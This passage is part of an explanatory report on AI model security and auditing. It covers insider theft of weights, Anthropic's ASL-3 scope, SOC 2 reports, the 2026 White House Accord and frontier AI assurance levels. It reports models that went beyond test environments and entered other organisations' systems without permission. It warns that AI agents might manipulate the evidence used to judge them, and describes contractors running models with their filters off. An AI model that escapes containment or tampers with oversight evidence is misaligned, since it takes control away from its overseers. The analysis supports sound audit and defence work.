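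A lack of published attacks can mislead, even when a chip is already on sale. Hess and colleagues recommended Genoa processors partly because nobody had published an attack on their power supply like those on older generations. The advice was sensible for that technique, but TEE.fail then used a different one to extract keys on Zen 5, the generation after Genoa. Until shortly before, researchers had believed that the necessary equipment cost as much as a house.

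A company with its own chips could provide better evidence by lending working servers to independent laboratories and letting them attack the hardware and publish what they find. Apple has promised researchers access to its servers at Google, but that access would not provide this evidence, because those servers use Intel and NVIDIA chips that researchers can already buy.

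## Theft of model weights by insiders: the limits of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

An AI company also has to protect its own model weights from its staff. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the filters and monitoring that the company applies to its customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its ASL-3 security standard for weights in May 2025, but the standard does not cover theft by the employees best placed to commit it.

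### Who can reach the weights

The accelerator needs both the model's weights and the user's request in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. One copy of such a model may need several accelerators, and a popular service runs many copies, some of them in other companies' data centres. A company that sells access to a model therefore can't keep its weights only in isolated storage.

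Several groups of staff work close to the weights. Researchers train and modify them, engineers run the servers and write the program that loads the weights, and administrators manage the decryption keys. A cloud provider's technicians may also handle the machines. Many of these people don't need direct access to the weights. A researcher who studies a model's answers, for example, can work through an interface that only accepts questions. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools of this kind and to end standing, high-privilege access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026).

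### What the standard covered in May 2025

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its two parts address misuse of the service and theft of the model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied both parts to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them.

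The security half is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It sorts the attackers as follows.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
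| State-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods | State-sponsored hackers who target Anthropic specifically |
| "Basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders |

The labels "basic" and "sophisticated" insider are misleading because Anthropic defines them by access, not skill. A basic insider has neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider, however unskilled, has standing access or can request temporary access. An expert hacker on the staff without such access therefore counts as a basic insider.

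Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic can meet it even if its controls would fail against them. The controls still apply to these insiders. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These requirements should stop many lone thieves, though two colluding employees could meet them.

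Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Copying out a model with a trillion two-byte weights, or two terabytes, would take more than two days at 10 megabytes per second and 23 days at one megabyte per second, which would give the security team time to notice. The limit gives users' data almost no protection, since a thief could send out one person's medical question in a fraction of a second. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only "over time".

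Anthropic said it had added more than 100 controls and was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It did not say how many exceptions there were. An auditor would want to know that number and who held the exceptions, because a standing exception for even one engineer could make the two-person rule ineffective.

### A footnote changed before the launch

Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded everyone with access to systems that process the weights, whether or not they worked for a state.

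Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the reasons in its record of changes. For weapons, the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees were capable of stealing the weights, so these employees did not change the risk much. For the other danger it considered, AI that could automate research, it was more concerned about sabotage by the AI than about theft.

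The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the model private. It is weaker if the thief sells or publishes the model, because a single theft could then give thousands of people a copy without safeguards. Anthropic can also repair its filters after a jailbreak, but it can't recall stolen weights. A theft is less likely because few people could carry it out, but it would be just as harmful.

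Critics also objected to the timing, which raised the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the standard as previously worded. The published documents don't show whether it could have. Anthropic may have had stricter temporary measures in place, or may have concluded that the earlier wording didn't match the risk.

The exclusion also weakens the standard's protection against outsiders. Criminal hackers are in scope, and they often get in by taking over an employee's computer. If that employee is an engineer who can reach the weights, the hackers gain much of the engineer's access. A defence that doesn't stop the engineer may not stop the hackers either, although the physical key and the second approval would still hinder them.

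Little of this was clear from the public announcement, where Anthropic described ASL-3 as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". That description would include an engineer who stole the weights for a rival company, but the standard excludes such engineers from its scope.

### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the weights can be no safer than those companies make them. Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams, but Habryka reasoned that such a team at a cloud provider could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines if it had an executive's support.

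Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections also applied in cloud environments. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change dealt with the objection. Anthropic's side also replied that the attack was out of scope and that executives at these companies were unlikely to approve it. On this reading, a cloud provider's executives count as sophisticated insiders.

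Habryka thought this definition of "insider" was too broad. He estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. The Anthropic side cited the US cybersecurity agency's definition, which seemed to support the broader reading, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

A technician may be able to log in to a server that processes the weights without being authorised to read them. The footnote refers to systems that process weights, so it appears to exclude the technician too. Anthropic's defender had taken it to mean authorised access to the weights themselves and, "even after asking around", could not explain the wording.

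Habryka put the chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6%. The attack may well be improbable, but the ambiguity about who counts as an insider matters for any audit. Two auditors who define the term differently could examine the same controls and disagree about whether Anthropic had met its standard.

### RAND's five security levels

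*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels against which Anthropic's standard can be compared. The first two are meant to defend against amateurs and opportunistic professionals, and the third adds cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the fourth and fifth as defending against attackers ranging from leading state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations.

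ASL-3 covers similar outsiders to RAND's third level but, unlike that level, excludes insiders who have access to the weights. Because both are numbered three, readers could easily assume they are equivalent.

For the two highest security levels, RAND strongly recommends trusted execution environments (TEEs) where they are available. The TEE must resist physical attacks, create and hold the key that encrypts the weights, and run only audited, signed code. The first condition is a problem for services on Intel and AMD processors, since both companies exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are meant to stop. For the fifth level, RAND also recommends a team of experts to search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights.

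### What the policy says now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer contains the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or replace them with measures at least as strong, but reserves the right to change the details.

The policy discusses powerful insiders mostly in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level. The company says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe.

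Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the February rewrite and read it as requiring protection against insiders. The company's plans, at least in version 3.4, are less definite. They include research into unusually strong security and a central record of all important AI development work, which Anthropic intends to have AI search for suspicious behaviour by insiders. This could help to catch a thief, but it does not guarantee that an attempted theft of the weights would fail.

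### Who has checked

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that outside auditors had examined its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It did not name the auditors or describe their suggestions. These audits did not cover the finished controls. The standard called for plans for further audits, including a check on a sample of the controls and tests by expert attackers, but it did not require Anthropic to share the findings with anyone but its management.

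Anthropic also held several security certifications, including a SOC 2 report. These cover the company's general controls and don't certify that it meets ASL-3.

The research organisation METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, not theft by staff. Anthropic's current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". They could confirm that it published its risk reports on time without examining whether an engineer could take the weights.

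A fuller review is mandatory when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report omits information that outsiders need. The reviewers must then receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

Employees are another check on the company, but tighter security can limit them, because hiding security details from potential thieves also hides them from staff who might notice that a control is too weak. Anthropic previously promised the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July 2026, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees. It gave the sensitivity of some information as a reason for the change.

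### Separate protection for data and weights

A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design that could prevent most employees from accessing the weights. The paper is a guide for people building such systems and does not describe how Anthropic's own servers work.

In this design, a key service releases the decryption key for the weights only to a TEE that passes attestation. The program in the TEE is a general loader and contains no secrets, so outsiders can read its code.

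Protecting users' data requires a separate arrangement from protecting the weights, one that keeps each question encrypted from the user's device to the trusted execution environment (TEE). Without it, a company could hide its weights perfectly from a cloud provider and still leave every user's conversation exposed. An audit of one arrangement therefore doesn't show whether the other works.

The location of the key service largely determines which insiders remain dangerous.

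| Location of the key service | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The cloud provider's standard service | The provider, or an administrator of the developer's account, could obtain decryption |
| A server run by the developer | The developer has to build and protect it, and keys travel over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | It is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

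RAND's two highest levels effectively require the last option. It removes the administrator who could change the rules for releasing the key, but several other insiders remain:

- Developers, or someone who controls the build computer, could put harmful code into the loader.
- An outsider could recruit an employee who is allowed to use the key service.
- Staff could forget to withdraw the key from an old version of the loader with a known flaw, which an attacker could then run again.

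The guide recommends reproducible builds, logs of every decryption and, for particularly dangerous models, a key service that stays offline until the system needs it. An auditor could check each of these. But the design protects the weights only while the model is answering requests. An insecure backup would still expose them, and researchers normally have readable weights before anyone encrypts them for the service. To prevent that access, a company would have to train the model inside a TEE as well, so that even its owner never had direct access. The guide mentions this possibility but doesn't work out the details.

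### Three insider cases

Insiders have targeted AI companies in ways that a review of server software would not always detect. The United States, for example, prosecuted a former Google engineer over secrets about the company's AI chips. An engineer can copy documents that the job allows them to read while the software works as designed, so auditors would have to examine who had access to the documents and whether anyone monitored large or unusual copying.

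In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A physical search might find a hidden microphone that a code review would miss. The measures Anthropic planned in 2024 included regular sweeps for surveillance devices.

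A software audit would have had a better chance in a case at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to run models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outsider in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

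The contractors' case partly supports Anthropic's reasons for excluding sophisticated insiders, because people used an unguarded model without stealing it. But Anthropic could end their access as soon as it found out, and it could not have switched off a stolen copy.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents at the leading developers now have many of the same permissions as employees. Anthropic's May 2025 list of attackers contains only people and organisations, although the company was already using Claude to help review routine code changes. The guide to confidential inference also describes its attackers as hackers, human insiders and the other parties to the system.

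In its 2026 policy, Anthropic goes further, defining insiders as "humans as well as AI systems themselves" and recommending that developers restrict and monitor what AI can do inside the company. Auditors can therefore no longer treat a list of employees as a complete list of insiders. The two-person rule also needs to be re-examined if one agent can prepare a change and another helps to review it, since copies of one model may share the same faults.

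Anthropic plans to use AI to search its records for misconduct by people and AI. The policy warns that sufficiently capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence used to judge them, so auditors would need some records that those systems cannot alter.

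## SOC 2 reports and the White House Accord: rules for stating what was audited

Most business customers of AI services get a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, and few get anything like the audits of Private AI Compute or WhatsApp. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives a formal opinion on a supplier's controls, such as its rules for granting staff access to data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the structure of these reports and the kinds of opinion accountants may give. In September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that outsiders would audit their safety controls, but nobody has yet set comparable rules for those audits.

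### What a SOC 2 report contains

The company under audit writes a large part of the report. Its managers describe the system, including its services, software, staff and data, and sign an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The accountants gather evidence and give their own opinion on the same points. If the managers describe only the programming interface that businesses use, the report doesn't cover the company's consumer app, even if both send requests to the same model.

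The accountants must examine security, which concerns unauthorised access. The managers also choose whether to include any of four optional categories: availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately). A law firm that sends contracts to a model would want confidentiality included, because that category covers deleting confidential information as well as protecting it.

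The AICPA publishes criteria for each category, but each company designs its own controls to meet them. For example, every company has to restrict access to sensitive data, but one might require a manager's approval while another might process the data in a TEE that no employee can open. Both can receive a favourable opinion, because the accountants judge each company's controls against the commitments it has made to its customers, and a company that commits to less has to demonstrate less.

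In a Type 1 report, the accountants assess the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. A Type 1 report dated 30 June could be favourable even if the company's access rules took effect only the day before.

The accountants can't examine every event in a year, so they test samples. Suppose a company gave staff access to customers' data 2,000 times, and ten of those grants lacked the required approval. If the accountants check 25 grants at random, they have about an 88% chance of missing all ten. If 100 grants lacked approval, the chance of missing them all would still be about 28%. Sampling can show whether staff usually follow a rule, but it is unlikely to find one person who broke it.

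Many AI developers rent computers from a cloud provider, and their accountants usually leave that provider's controls out of the SOC 2 examination. Under this carve-out method, the developer names the type of service it buys and lists the controls it expects the provider to have. The accountants can examine the provider's controls as well, but only if the provider cooperates. The carve-out is reasonable when the provider has its own SOC 2 report, though customers then have to obtain both reports and check that they cover the same data centres and dates. The developer's report alone would contain little about the risk of a technician attaching an interposer to a server.

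Customers are responsible for some controls, typically keeping their access keys secret and closing the accounts of people who leave. If a customer forgets to close a former employee's account, that person might still be able to read the customer's stored conversations, even when every control at the AI company works as described.

The accountants also restrict the use of a SOC 2 report to customers, business partners and others who know enough about the service to understand it. Companies usually ask those readers to sign a confidentiality agreement. The general public sees only a badge or a sentence on the company's website, without the list of exclusions.

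### Four opinions with fixed meanings

The accountants must choose one of four types of opinion. A problem is "material" if it is serious enough to affect readers' decisions, and "pervasive" if it affects much of the system.

| Opinion | When accountants give it | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | They have enough evidence and found no material problem | A few former employees kept their accounts for a day too long, but could not reach any data |
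| Qualified | They found a material problem in one area, or lacked evidence about one area | Nobody reviewed engineers' access to stored conversations for six months |
| Adverse | They found material and pervasive problems | Staff throughout the company shared administrators' passwords |
| Disclaimer | They lacked so much evidence that they cannot give an opinion | The company had lost most of its access records |

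An unqualified opinion is one without reservations, which is the result companies want. It still gives only reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. In a Type 2 report, the accountants also list their tests and any exceptions they found, which customers would miss if they read only the opinion. For example, the accountants might record that two of 25 former employees had kept their accounts for a week after leaving, and still give an unqualified opinion because another control made up for the lapse.

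A security consultancy can word its conclusions as it likes. NCC Group's phrase "reasonable coverage" in its Google audit has no standard definition, so readers can't compare it with another firm's use of the same words. But the consultants were also free to explain that Google could still expose users' data if the whole company decided to. None of the four standard SOC 2 opinions conveys that. The SOC 2 process treats managers as responsible for the controls and doesn't require accountants to consider the company itself as an attacker.

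### Reading a company's claim

Apple's SOC 3 reports on Private Cloud Compute are based on the same kind of examination as SOC 2 reports but leave out the detailed tests. They name an exact period and a single system, which checks new servers, so a reader can tell that the accountants did not examine the AI models' answers or the servers at Google. The reports also leave out physical security at three outside firms, which is an example of a carve-out.

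Anthropic's SOC 2 report does not certify its ASL-3 standard. A customer of any AI company needs to check which products the company's SOC 2 report covers, which of the five trust services categories its managers chose, whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2, and when the period ended. The phrase "SOC 2 compliant" doesn't give any of this information, and accountants don't award a pass mark that would justify it.

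### An employee who passes every test

Suppose an AI company keeps conversations for 30 days so that a small team can investigate abuse of its model. Maria, a member of the team, has permission to search the conversations by account name. She looks up her former husband and reads his questions about a custody dispute. The company's accountants later test five controls.

| Control | Evidence | Result |
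|---|---|---|
| A manager approves access | Maria's approval is on file | Pass |
| Managers review access every quarter | Maria still needed it for her job | Pass |
| Staff sign in with a physical security key | Maria used hers | Pass |
| The system logs every search | The log includes Maria's search | Pass |
| Staff take privacy training | Maria completed the course | Pass |

The accountants made no mistake in these tests. Each control worked as the company described it, but none required anyone to ask why Maria had made the search. If the team made 12,000 searches that year and the accountants looked at 25 of them, they would have had a one in 480 chance of seeing hers, and they would also have needed to recognise it as improper.

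The company could require a case number for every search, automatically check it against open investigations, and have someone outside the team follow up any mismatch. Maria might still enter a real case number, but her search would then have to match the account under investigation.

The accountants could have objected to the design. If the company had promised customers that staff would read conversations only to investigate abuse, approval and logging might not be enough to keep that promise. But objecting on these grounds takes more judgement than checking that an approval exists, and every control in the table is common and sensible. A security consultancy asked to consider insiders would more likely have started by asking what an approved user could do with the search tool.

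### What independence requires

Accountants have a detailed code on independence. Among other things, it bars those who work on an audit from owning shares in the client or making decisions for its managers, and it limits when they can review their own work. Other accountants periodically review each firm's audits. The client still chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest that the code reduces but does not remove. Security consultancies may have strict rules of their own, but no single code covers all of them.

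Cohn (2026) reports in *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* that the AICPA is reconsidering how its rules should deal with private equity and new technology. Private equity creates a difficulty because a fund that invests in an accounting firm may also own part of a company the firm audits. Christina Ho, a former member of the US audit regulator's board who now works at Oath Verified, believes the AICPA should hear more from technology companies. These companies could explain systems that accountants may not understand, but some have interests of their own because they buy audits or sell software to auditors.

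### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the agreement to incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta went beyond their test environments. In four of these incidents, Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

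The companies that signed are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple did not sign, although Anthropic's models run in Microsoft's and Amazon's data centres.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the two-page text, which sets out four layers of control:

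- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody corrects any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- A committee of independent directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external teams.

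An external audit could be more useful if the company's directors receive the auditors' report. Consultancies often report to the managers who hired them, and those managers may prefer to keep bad news to themselves. Directors can demand fixes even if the managers object, though they also have a duty to the company and may not want to publish its weaknesses.

The companies set the first dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

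| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet and review its compliance |

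The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the directors' meeting only as an aim. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before anyone outside it had tested any of its controls.

The order of the dates is also awkward, because the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor can use that month to plan the work and learn about the company. But if the company asks the auditor to help write the standards, the auditor may later have to judge its own advice.

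### What the companies have not defined

The signatories set no qualifications for the "auditor or evaluator", which could be an accounting firm, a security consultancy or a research organisation that tests dangerous abilities. An accountant may know how to check whether managers approved each request for access, but not how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. A model evaluator may be able to test for hidden abilities but have no experience of checking access records.

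They also require independence without defining it. A company could hire a firm that already earns most of its income from that company, or one that shares an investor with it. The company decides whether that counts as independent, at least until the signatories agree on a rule.

The scope is just as open, because the first layer mentions areas "like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company could add the theft of model weights or misuse of users' data, but it doesn't have to. An auditor could test whether a model refuses to help with a chemical weapon without checking whether an engineer can read customers' conversations or copy the weights. The Accord deals most directly with one kind of insider, an AI system that uses its access in ways its developer did not intend.

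Even for the controls in scope, the auditor is to assess whether they are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. In Maria's case, the log operated as intended. If a company plans to check its logs once a year, an auditor can confirm that it does so without asking whether that is often enough. The minimum standards due in January could help, but they are internal, and the White House statement doesn't require the companies to publish them.

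The commitments don't require the audit to be published. The directors receive the auditors' findings, but customers might learn only that an audit took place. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the Accord names no auditors and is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which often pursues companies that mislead consumers about privacy.

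### Criticism from the people who sell audits

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that audits technology companies. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the Accord but argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of vastly different quality, and that customers who saw only the announcements couldn't tell the difference. One developer might give experienced auditors wide access and let them report whatever they found. The other might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report.

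Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, defined criteria, disclosure of business relationships before the work starts, and independent review of the auditors' work. The reports should state their scope, limitations and important findings. These requirements are close to the rules that already govern SOC 2 reports. Desai also thinks an AI audit needs both technical evaluators and people experienced in checking company controls, since neither group is automatically qualified to do the whole job.

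Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors as well as the public, because it prevents careless competitors from undercutting them. Undercutting is a real danger when the client pays, because a thorough audit takes longer, costs more and is more likely to embarrass the client. A company that only needs to show that it hired an auditor has good reasons to choose a cheaper one.

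Both firms would gain from stricter rules. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as Desai's article discloses, so requiring accreditation would bring it customers and keep out some rivals. The requirement might also exclude small research groups that know more about AI models than an accounting firm does. This commercial interest is a good reason to question who should accredit auditors and on what terms. It is a weaker reason to oppose disclosure, which would expose Schellman's client relationships along with everyone else's.

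Desai gives an example of how existing audit practice might develop. The AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, recently announced a service that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's technical tests, repeated every quarter. For software that changes often, quarterly tests are more suitable than an annual report. However, they would not have found Maria unless they covered staff searches.

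### The case for leaving the rules loose

The administration prefers cooperation to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this approach when the White House presented the Accord. Trump told reporters that it was hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, and praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The models are complex, but that is also a reason for outsiders to check them, because customers are even less able to understand them on their own.

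A better argument for flexibility is that detailed rules could soon be out of date. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in technology had helped make obsolete the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI. If the White House had written a fixed list of tests in 2025, the list might not have covered the incidents that led to the Accord. Members of Congress also disagree about what a law should contain, whereas the companies have already agreed to hire auditors.

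Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a start". Mascellino reports that the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves room for later laws. Early audits could show which tests are useful before anyone makes them compulsory. Strict qualifications might also leave too few auditors for six large companies that each need to hire one by the end of December. Desai accepts part of this argument and warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

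The companies could remain free to choose their tests and still disclose which ones an auditor used. Even if they changed their methods every month, they could publish the auditor's name, the scope, the dates and any business ties. They could also learn more from one another's audits if the reports followed a common structure.

Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks voluntary promises are not enough and calls for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers towards unsafe decisions. Liability would give a company a reason to want an honest audit, since an undetected flaw could cost it far more than the auditor's fee. It might also make the company's lawyers reluctant to put any flaw in writing, which is one reason some supporters of audits want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith.

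### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more precise system eight months before the Accord. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would use unpublished company information to check the claims of companies that develop such systems and to compare the companies' practices with relevant standards.

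The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They are unrelated to the numbered security levels that RAND and Anthropic use, which describe the attackers a company can withstand.

| Level | How the auditors work | What the audit can support | Recommendation or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company, as in the best current AI audits | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | A starting point for frontier AI generally |
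| AAL-2 | They see more private information and look at risks across the company | Conclusions that depend less on the company's word | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | They take fewer assumptions on trust and examine the company more widely | Greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | They can test for deception across the company's relevant systems and practices | Confidence that the company has not deceived them in any important way | Not yet feasible |

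The levels differ in how auditors would check, for example, who can read stored conversations. At AAL-1, a company might give the auditors a list of 40 employees, and the auditors would check that each had a manager's approval. At AAL-2, the auditors might extract the list from the access system themselves, interview some of the employees and read the records of emergency access. To reach AAL-4, they would also have to rule out a second copy of the conversations on a system that nobody had mentioned. That is much harder, because the company has many machines and ample opportunity to hide one.

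NCC Group's 2025 audit of Google would probably rank near the bottom of this scale, because Google supplied much of the evidence. The consultants had no particular reason to suspect Google of deception, but they could not have ruled it out with the methods they used.

An insider can also mislead the auditors without the company's knowledge. If an engineer has deleted log entries to hide a theft, honest managers may hand over the altered log and assure the auditors that it is complete. Brundage and colleagues define their highest level in terms of deception by the company, but evidence the auditors collect themselves would also help when an insider is the one deceiving them. An audit at a lower level could miss both kinds of deception, because a manager who has been misled and one who is lying may give the same answer.

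Unlike the signatories of the Accord, Brundage and colleagues explicitly include the theft of models and users' data. They also want auditors to consider the whole organisation, including its computers, staff and decisions, because a company can have serious weaknesses even when one component is sound. Under this approach, auditors examining the software that answers customers would also ask about backups, researchers' access and models that only employees use.

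Brundage and colleagues' proposals on auditor independence fill several of the gaps in the Accord. Auditors would disclose financial ties to the company and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body, modelled on the US regulator of financial auditors, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also recommend urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

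The paper's broad support within the field is encouraging, but it comes partly from people with an interest in this market, who might carry out the audits. The paper's many contributors include staff of AIUC and UL Solutions, which certify products, and of research organisations that evaluate AI models. Brundage and colleagues note that a contributor doesn't necessarily agree with every claim.

The proposal also addresses how audits go out of date, which neither the Accord nor an annual SOC 2 report handles well. Auditors would state the conditions under which their findings remained valid, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. For a service that uses attestation, one condition could be that the software's measurement still matches that of the version the auditors examined. A phone that received a different measurement could warn its user that nobody had audited the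 new version.
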